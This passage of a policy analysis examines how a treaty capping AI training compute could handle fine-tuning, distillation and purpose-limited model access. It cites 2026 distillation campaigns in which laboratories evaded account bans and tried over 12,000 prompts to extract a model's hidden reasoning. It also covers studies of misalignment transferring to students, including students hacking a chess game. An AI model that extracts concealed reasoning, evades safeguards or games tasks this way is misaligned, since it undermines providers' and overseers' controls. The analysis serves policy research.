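Scher and colleagues propose such a ceiling in their draft treaty. Any training on a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, and a post-training run may not exceed 10^23 FLOP. As with new training, monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP, and above that level developers must submit their code and data for review before starting and use only approved techniques. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the copies show worrying capabilities.

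The draft lets people keep using over-cap models partly because so many are already public, but its drafters think states can still prevent large modifications to them. Without a limit on modifications, the owner of an over-cap model could keep training it indefinitely and call this fine-tuning.

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the draft treaty sets a fixed limit on post-training, although *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for modifications that increase capabilities. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes the fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047, a vetoed California bill. The bill would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right after 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million of further training. That compute threshold is 300 times the draft treaty's ceiling, and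 crossing it would have triggered duties instead of a prohibition.

A worked example shows how much room the draft leaves. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 37 billion active parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-V3, on 100 million tokens. The formula for training compute gives

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) ≈ 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

This is about 4,500 times below the ceiling and 450 times below the point where monitoring starts. An H100 chip can perform 989 × 10^12 operations a second at its standard precision for training. Sixteen of them at 40 percent utilisation perform about 6.3 × 10^15, so the run would take about an hour. The same chips would need far longer for the larger amounts in the debate:

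| Training | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s at 40 percent utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuning example | 2.2 × 10^19 | 1 hour |
| Start of monitoring in the draft treaty | 10^22 | 18 days |
| Post-training ceiling in the draft treaty | 10^23 | 6 months |
| Original training of DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 16 years |
| Fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 | 150 years |

These times cover only the arithmetic. Memory can be a tighter limit, because the hardware has to keep all 671 billion parameters of a model like DeepSeek-V3 available, not only the active ones. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, too little to retrain every weight of such a model in the usual way. People often train a small set of added weights instead, as Schreiber and Goldstein did with DeepSeek-V3.1.

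Lowering the ceiling a thousandfold would still permit the run in the example, and would also bring an enormous amount of ordinary work under the treaty. A compute ceiling can't prevent small changes in behaviour, including the loss of refusals.

The ceiling does better against large gains in capability. For any model over the strictest cap, it allows fine-tuning with less than a tenth of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3 it allows 3 percent, or about 450 billion tokens. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning improves a model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, only when it reaches 14.4 percent of the original compute. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and V3 about 3 × 10^24. Both figures are rounded, but the difference suggests that turning V3 into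 R1 took several times the compute the ceiling would permit.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence on the other side. It surveys improvements to finished models that need little compute. For most of them, matching the benchmark gain through extra training would have taken more than 5 times the original compute, and for some more than 20 times. Fine-tuning for such an improvement typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3 that would be at most 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the draft would allow with inspectors' approval. Some of the improvements, such as better prompts, don't change the weights, so no rule on fine-tuning would cover them. The ceiling therefore blocks gains that come from large amounts of further training, but a clever technique that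 needs little compute could still improve a model. This is partly why the draft also restricts research.

The post-training ceiling is also harder to enforce than the cap on new training. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored would need two years to reach the cap, but only 73 days to reach the ceiling. Both times assume, as Scher and colleagues do, a faster, less precise number format and 50 percent utilisation. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s would reach the ceiling in less than two weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders can find most unconcealed facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much worse below that size. The ceiling should hold for companies that work in declared data centers, but a group with a small secret cluster could exceed it.

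Another gap in the draft is that the limit applies to each run, so someone could train the same weights repeatedly and stay under it every time. The EU AI Act refers to cumulative training compute, and a treaty ceiling should probably do the same, although inspectors could add up only the runs they knew about.

### Safety repairs and specialised models

A complete ban on fine-tuning would also take away one of the main ways a developer can fix its own model. Such a fix can take very little training. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. A ban would prevent hospitals, manufacturers and others from fine-tuning a general model for their work.

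One reply is that providers can make repairs without changing the weights, by adding or retraining a classifier, as Anthropic did after Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. This works well against misuse, where the provider knows what kind of request or output to block, but less well against a model's own bad tendencies, which may show up in any kind of task.

Steering means adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs, for example by weakening the toxic-persona feature, without changing the weights. Vetter and colleagues used it to bring misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of misbehaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports less success with a larger model, a version of Llama-3.3-70B that gave misaligned answers 40.7 percent of the time after training on risky financial advice,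 up from zero. Two forms of steering toward honesty reduced this only to 24.2 and 20.8 percent, but raised the model's score on a separate honesty test above its original level, so steering seems to fix some faults much better than others.

Repair by fine-tuning isn't fully reliable either. *An Emergent Mirage* at first found that a few good examples restored a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the data. With lengths equalised, the models could go back and forth repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example in which further training an image-handling model on harmless data lowered one response's misalignment score from 95 to 55. Developers will probably want both kinds of repair, and a full ban on fine-tuning would prevent this one.

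Specialised uses can often do without fine-tuning. A hospital can include its guidelines in each request, and O'Brien and colleagues showed that models can use supplied documents even on subjects missing from their training. But longer requests cost more to process, and Qi and colleagues note that fine-tuning often gives better and more stable results. A ban would therefore raise costs for these users and make performance somewhat worse, but would only sometimes make the application unworkable.

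The other reply is to grant licences. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities its director considers safe. Some of these may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Small repairs wouldn't need an exception, since the draft leaves all training below 10^22 FLOP free of oversight.

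Under a stricter ban, licences could work for closed models, because there is one known applicant and testers can compare the model before and after the change. The tests would have to cover many kinds of behaviour and couldn't rule out a hidden trigger. If licences followed the draft's rules for exceptions, either the United States or China could veto one, and a model with a dangerous fault might stay in service while they argued. A treaty could avoid this delay by letting providers make small repairs immediately and report them afterwards, as long as they kept the old version for comparison.

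## Bans on distillation

Even if a company keeps a model's weights secret and forbids all fine-tuning, its customers can still copy part of the model's ability by training another model on its answers. A ban on distillation therefore has to govern what people do with text after they receive it.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The distiller usually starts with a pretrained student and a large set of prompts on the subjects where it wants the student to improve. It sends the prompts to the teacher, saves the answers, discards the poor ones and trains the student to reproduce the rest. The formula is the same as for fine-tuning, with the teacher's answers as the target answers.

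A distiller that holds the teacher's weights can also use the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the single token it picks. An API customer usually gets only text. *BRIDGE* (2025) warns that training on bare answers often leads to superficial pattern matching. Distillers usually address this by collecting the teacher's reasoning too, so that the student learns the steps as well as the result. In another method, the student attempts the task and the teacher grades the attempt.

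### Why a compute cap is exposed

A compute cap covers the operations used to train a new model, but not those used to train the teacher model it is distilled from. A student model trained below the cap can therefore acquire abilities from a teacher trained above it. Barnett argues that a training threshold works only if the models people can train below it stay harmless, and distillation makes that less likely.

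Pistillo and Villalobos treat distillation as a loophole in compute thresholds. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. Other cases saved more, and they take a tenfold saving as a rough upper figure. With a tenfold saving, a developer under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could distill a model as strong as an ordinary one trained with 10^25 FLOP. That gain equals about two years of algorithmic progress, if algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Most of their examples date from 2023 or earlier, so the saving may be different now.

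They also describe a developer that trains a large teacher, never releases it and sells only the student. A cap would stop anyone from training new teachers of this kind, but existing ones would remain, including any that companies have kept private.

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the US House committee on China. According to the Reuters report in The News, OpenAI had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reach its models through third-party routers that masked their source, and the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. Taipei Times (2026) quotes OpenAI as accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. The policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood told the committee in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

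On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns, which the company had attributed to seven Chinese laboratories by September.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
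|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

The seventh, SenseTime, bought transcripts from data vendors. Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as coming from their own models, and kept exchanges for training.

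The US government backed the companies in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six firms and called distillation the core of their strategy. It states that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, Kimi K3's weights, which anyone can download, contain some of the ability of a closed over-cap model, although Moonshot published them only a few weeks after Fable 5 went on general sale.

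The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and TechInformed found no public reply from the three laboratories accused in February. Alibaba had not responded when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked about an earlier accusation in June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who attributes the claims to "technological hegemony anxiety" and says the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees with the second point, since it regards distilling one's own models as legitimate. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain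 Chinese AI models.

The evidence that the laboratories collected Claude's answers looks strong, because Anthropic saw the traffic itself and traced some accounts to individual researchers. It is far less clear how much the answers helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central, but that is weak evidence about what the models would have been like without it. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models distilled for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after R1, so they must mean later versions of the DeepSeek models or have made a mistake.

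### A student below the monitoring line

For a rough calculation, suppose that each of the 16 million exchanges in the February count contains 2,000 tokens, and that someone trains a student model with 30 billion active parameters on all of them once.

D = (16 × 10^6) × 2,000 = 3.2 × 10^10 tokens

C ≈ 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP

This training run would use less than the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring starts in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilisation, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would finish it in about 11 days. A second pass over the data would exceed the threshold, but the distiller could stay below it by making two passes over only the better half of the exchanges.

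Training on Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would take 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP under the same assumptions. Inspectors would have to approve that run, though it would be below the draft's post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP.

The calculation leaves out the student's pretraining. A developer could avoid that step by starting from an existing open-weight model, or could train a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 5.5 trillion tokens before reaching the strictest cap. The calculation also leaves out the compute the teacher uses to generate the answers. At two operations per parameter for each token, a teacher with 100 billion active parameters would add about 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^22, just over the monitoring threshold. But the draft defines a training run as computation that optimises a model's parameters, so the teacher's share would probably not count.

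### What a student picks up

A student model can learn far more from a teacher model's reasoning than from answers alone, at least when the problems are within the student's reach. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on reasoning from small or mid-sized models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student scored 0.76 percent before fine-tuning, 3.43 percent after training only on questions and answers, and 52 to 55 percent after training on the teachers' reasoning. The gain from reasoning was much smaller on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the student scored 11.25 percent with questions and answers alone and 16.33 percent with the best teacher's reasoning.

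*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) cites work in which a strong teacher's reasoning exceeded what a weak student could learn. But better methods help a student learn more from the same teacher. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student with 9 billion parameters consulted a stronger model during long tasks, then trained on its own attempts in light of that advice. Working alone afterwards, it scored 30.3 on a test of agent work, against 30.6 for a 35-billion-parameter model of the same generation. On the method's main test, a student that only imitated the consulted responses scored 4.4 points lower than one trained with the method.

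These tests are narrow, and a student that matches its teacher on one may fall well short elsewhere. The White House made a similar point in an April memo, which said distilled products could appear comparable "on select benchmarks", according to ASIS.

Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can also help a model reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges it trains on contain little about either, because better general reasoning helps in every field. Anthropic gives no figures and has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the claim is plausible. It is also compatible with the finding by O'Brien and colleagues that harmless fine-tuning doesn't restore facts filtered out of pretraining, because a student model that reasons better can make more of the facts it already has or can look up.

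A teacher model's safeguards mostly don't transfer to the model distilled from it. Distillers don't get the provider's classifiers, and those who collect coding sessions have little reason to include refusals.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that students can also acquire traits from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. For example, the experimenters told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats, although the data never mentioned them.

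The effect depended on teacher and student sharing a base model. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. If two models start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions training one on the other's outputs moves it toward the other, whatever the outputs are about. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that the signal is mostly found at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens.

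Later work has loosened this condition but not overturned it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between small models with different starting weights, data, sizes and architectures, but it was much weaker than between copies of the same model. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students preferred the target animal more than any control student did, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, those figures fell to 19 percent and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two larger models, OLMo and Qwen.

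The traits can be more serious than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess and trained students on number sequences it had written. The students tried to hack the game in 58.3 percent of episodes, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. A skill also transferred when a student was trained on unrelated answers from a teacher that had been trained to count letters. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent.

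The transfer of hidden traits from teacher to student has limited bearing on the cap. A student that shares an over-cap teacher's base model is itself over the cap, so it isn't exempt. A laboratory that distills a rival's closed model normally starts from a different base, in which case hidden traits should mostly not transfer. The greater danger is to a developer that trains new versions of its own model on text from earlier ones. A tendency to cheat could be passed on through data that passes every filter and inspection, which is a loss-of-control problem rather than a misuse problem.

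### What providers and governments can do

A company's terms of service give it grounds to close accounts. The terms don't bind a laboratory that buys transcripts from a reseller, because the laboratory never agreed to them.

A single request for a data analysis is harmless, so Anthropic looks for patterns such as tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, synchronised timing and shared payment methods. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Distillers adapt just as fast to bans. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

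In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that distillation can be stopped. Chinese professors, programmers and hobbyists pay for access to American models through the same grey market, which supplies fake identity documents and recruits people in poor countries to pass checks in person. Prices can be 70 to 90 percent below the official ones, partly because resellers sell their customers' logs to model developers. Distillation from bought logs is the hardest to detect, because the logs come from real people doing real work. Anthropic believes MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller and collect such logs.

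Providers can also withhold the reasoning that student models learn most from. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, and the full version is encrypted. Laboratories have responded by looking for ways to make the model restate the full version. One tried more than 12,000 different requests and then used the successful ones at scale. *The Distillation Game* found that summaries still helped student models, though less than full reasoning did.

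The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. The agencies also report that distillers already test for such countermeasures. A customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it, which could be dangerous in medicine or engineering, so an open refusal seems better. Zhipu gave up on extracting Fable 5's hacking skills after Anthropic's ordinary cyber safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. A careful provider can protect only its own model, so a treaty would need to hold all providers to the same standard.

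Export rules have been either too broad or too politically risky to use. Uren notes that the June order probably would have prevented Chinese distillation of Fable 5, but only because it effectively stopped everyone from using the model. The US government also planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. Anthropic argues that limits on chip exports help, since distillation at scale needs advanced chips. That is fair for the largest campaigns, but 16 chips would be enough for the example above.

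All these measures are designed for a situation in which the Chinese government tolerates the practice. A treaty would oblige China to police its own companies, which it can do far more effectively than Anthropic can. But measures taken by providers protect only closed models. Anyone with enough hardware can privately run an over-cap open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V3 as a teacher, with access to all its output probabilities. In that case, the ban can be enforced only during the student's training.

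### Inspecting the training data

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would already let inspectors see the data for runs above the monitoring threshold, and the treaty's technical body could leave distillation from over-cap models off its list of approved techniques. This is the most promising form of the ban for large runs in declared data centers. However, inspectors would have to recognise text generated by the over-cap model, and a developer could have another model paraphrase it first.

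Smaller runs would go unreported. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two fixes, both designed for thresholds that trigger duties. Regulators could cover every student model whose teacher was over the threshold, whatever the student's own compute, or they could lower the threshold for distilled models by the amount of compute that distillation saves. A tenfold reduction would lower the draft treaty's monitoring threshold to 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen unmonitored H100s can reach in under two days. The first fix suits a cap better because it requires no estimate of the savings, but it works only if inspectors can identify the teacher model. Either rule could deter an Alibaba-sized effort by a company with declared facilities, but would not stop a small group with a few chips and a purchased dataset.

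### Public text

Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation, in answer to the question Fortune (2026) raised about where industry-standard practice begins. That definition suits a company protecting its product, but authorisation is irrelevant to a compute cap. A small model that Anthropic distills from its own Mythos 5 gets around the cap just as much as one that Alibaba distills in secret. A treaty would also have to cover owners who distill their own models, probably with licences, since companies also use distillation to make models that are cheaper to run.

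Public text is harder to regulate, because people post answers, articles and code that over-cap models wrote, and anyone who trains on recent web pages is learning a little from those models. Banning that would amount to banning training on the web. A treaty could instead regulate the deliberate collection of more than some number of tokens, whether by prompting an over-cap model to produce training data or by acquiring transcripts for that purpose. This would cover the most useful material, a model's step-by-step reasoning, which ordinary web pages seldom include. The rule would also have to cover collections of transcripts that others have posted online. Otherwise, a laboratory could publish the transcripts it had collected and then download them as public text.

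## Access limited to research or another stated purpose

A purpose limit opens an over-cap model only to people doing a stated kind of work, such as safety research or the defence of critical software. The restrictions discussed so far leave the model open to any customer the provider accepts. Whoever sets a purpose limit must decide who qualifies, which projects they may carry out, and how deep their access goes. The shallowest access lets people send queries. Deeper access lets them observe or alter the model's internal activity, and the deepest gives them the weights.

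Admitting fewer people mainly reduces misuse. How much the restriction reduces theft depends on the level of access each user gets, since anyone who receives the weights can pass them on. Its effect on loss of control depends on which projects are permitted, and above all on whether they include building better AI.

"Research" is also ambiguous. Some researchers study the model itself, and many in this small group need access to its internals. A much larger group, including biologists and security engineers, uses the model as a tool and only needs to query it.

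### Why queries are often not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls query-only access "black-box". Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights, internal activity and gradients, which show how a small change to a weight or an input would change the result. It also allows fine-tuning. Separately, auditors may get documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

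The main argument for giving auditors more than query access is that queries can reveal a fault but can't establish that a model has none, because nobody can try every input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which it doesn't, but one who can see the model's internal activity can train a small classifier to predict from it whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics, which is stronger evidence that it won't flatter the user's views. Auditors can also use gradients to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards, and fine-tuning to find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, as a thief would with stolen weights.

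*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it carries fewer risks and its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Black-box access works well for a regulator who wants to know what customers can get out of a model, but poorly for one worried about theft or a fault the model rarely shows.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what kinds of model access safety researchers use. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's inner workings, or the 19 on alignment relied on an API alone, but five of the 15 on model evaluation did. Academics mostly studied open models, while company researchers used their companies' own. The sample began with papers from five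 AI companies and research groups, so it probably overstates how common inside access is.

Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access determined which projects they took on. Seven also mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models and so can't be studied on small ones. This is less of a problem now, because anyone with enough hardware can inspect an over-cap model such as Kimi K3. But under a cap nobody could train a new model to match the closed ones, so researchers who wanted to study an ability found only in closed models would depend on the owners of those models.

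Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that gives auditors deep access to a model without letting them copy its weights. The auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's servers. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to be run on the real one, or work at the developer's site, as nuclear inspectors do. Under the remote arrangements, some results that look harmless, such as the products of weights and internal activity, may let the recipient reconstruct the weights, so someone has to rule on disputed requests.

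### What companies offer outsiders

Offers of access have improved since 2023, but unevenly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They suggest black-box access with minimal information for a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information for a step change. They found that outside evaluators can often only query a model, and have days rather than weeks to work. AISI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals as highly limited, and third-party access in general as dependent on the developer's discretion.

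Anthropic has made exceptions for some outside researchers and evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) records that Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, employee-level access. Anthropic's ordinary programme for outside researchers offered about $1,000 in API credits under the standard usage policies. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic showed the evaluator METR five passages that it had redacted from the public version of a risk report, and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page announced in September 2026 that the consulting firm Accenture would help embed evaluators inside Anthropic. Both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

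In the same month, however, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). A company can choose to let one outsider see what an employee sees and still turn away a government tester. A treaty that preserved over-cap models for research would therefore have to require their owners to give researchers access.

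Deeper access also increases the risk from each person admitted. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that does not refuse requests to help with a cyberattack. This risk is a reason to give deep access to few people, under supervision, and to judge each of their projects individually.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing restricted a model to defensive use and gave its users no deep access. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. They sent requests through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, and Anthropic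 committed up to $100 million in credits to pay for them.

Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after about a month. Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that by July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities.

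These are Anthropic's figures, but outsiders checked some of the results. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6 percent were real and that 62.4 percent were high or critical.

Repairs came much more slowly. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start, so it achieves less while flaws remain unpatched. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, though a compute cap could lengthen that period.

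"Defensive security" is also a loose category. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer, which was a good use but had little to do with finding flaws in software.

### Who chose the partners

Anthropic chose the first partners itself. When it proposed adding about 70 more, the White House objected. According to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion*, officials worried about misuse and about whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity to add users without slowing the service for government. A government that can block other users may therefore do so partly to protect its own access, and not only to prevent misuse.

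In June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that each first had to meet the company's security requirements, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools.

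The choice of partners also has commercial effects, because a security company that is left out has to compete with others that have a better model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that OpenAI was vetting defenders for a less guarded version of GPT-5.5.

In October, Anthropic replaced case-by-case selection with published criteria. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and Glasswing's members move into the third.

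| Tier | Who may apply | Main permitted work | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | No default limit | 2 days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 | 2 weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each with the US government |

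Identity checks are fairly demanding. Individuals show a government photo ID, and testing firms need evidence such as an accreditation or credit for a published vulnerability. Checks on purpose rely more on trust. Applicants describe their work and attest to their own security controls, and in-house red teams confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to look for misuse, but some organisations are exempt.

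By default, members may work only on their own organisation's systems. A firm that wants to serve clients needs a separate approval, and its clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Approval covers people and types of work, and decisions take two days, which leaves no time to judge individual projects. This is probably the only way to handle so many applicants, but the vetting would be too loose for anyone seeking access to the model's internals.

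### Access through a contractor

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of outsiders in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. About two weeks later they were still using the model, though reportedly not for cyberattacks.

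Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, which is a guess. The number of people is the more important point, because approving 50 organisations can give access to a very large number of employees and contractors. Still, nobody has reported that the Discord group obtained the weights, and Anthropic could end the group's access once it found the route.

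### The LLaMA leak

Meta had no such remedy in 2023, because it had distributed the model weights. In February of that year it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, under a licence for noncommercial research. Researchers in academia, government and civil society could apply for access, as could industrial laboratories, and Meta decided case by case. Approved applicants downloaded the weights.

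About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which users download directly from one another. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the torrent kept circulating. Within days a programmer had published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta to criticise how it had handled the release. A month later Meta released the next version, Llama 2, openly and allowed most commercial use.

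LLaMA was not an over-cap model even by the strictest proposal. Meta trained the largest version on 1.4 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (65 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP,

about half of the 10^24 cap. No catastrophe followed, and the leak probably helped many academics who had struggled to get models to study. But the purpose limit failed completely. The licence bound only people who had accepted it, and one breach was enough to give everyone else the file.

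The number of holders matters more than how carefully anyone vets them. Suppose that each of n holders has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^n.

If each holder of a model's weights independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 2 percent with two holders and 87 percent with 200. Giving the weights to even a modest number of approved laboratories for a limited purpose is therefore likely to end in an open release.

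### The two smallpox collections

The World Health Organization (WHO) has kept the number of authorised holders of the smallpox virus at two for about four decades. Dozens of laboratories had stocks in the 1970s. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, died of smallpox she had caught in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory. The WHO pressed laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over. By 1984 the only authorised collections were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow. Russia moved the Moscow collection to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia, in 1994.

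Scientists who want to work with the live virus need WHO approval for each project. Since 1999 an international advisory committee has reviewed their proposals, asking whether the work is essential to public health and whether it needs live virus. The committee also monitors approved projects through regular progress reports. Approved work has contributed to better diagnostic tests and two antiviral drugs now on the US market.

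The rules also let other laboratories use pieces of the virus's DNA, but none may hold more than 20 percent of the genome, and nobody may assemble a complete one. WHO teams inspect containment, security, staff training and record-keeping at both sites about every two years, and the WHO publishes their reports.

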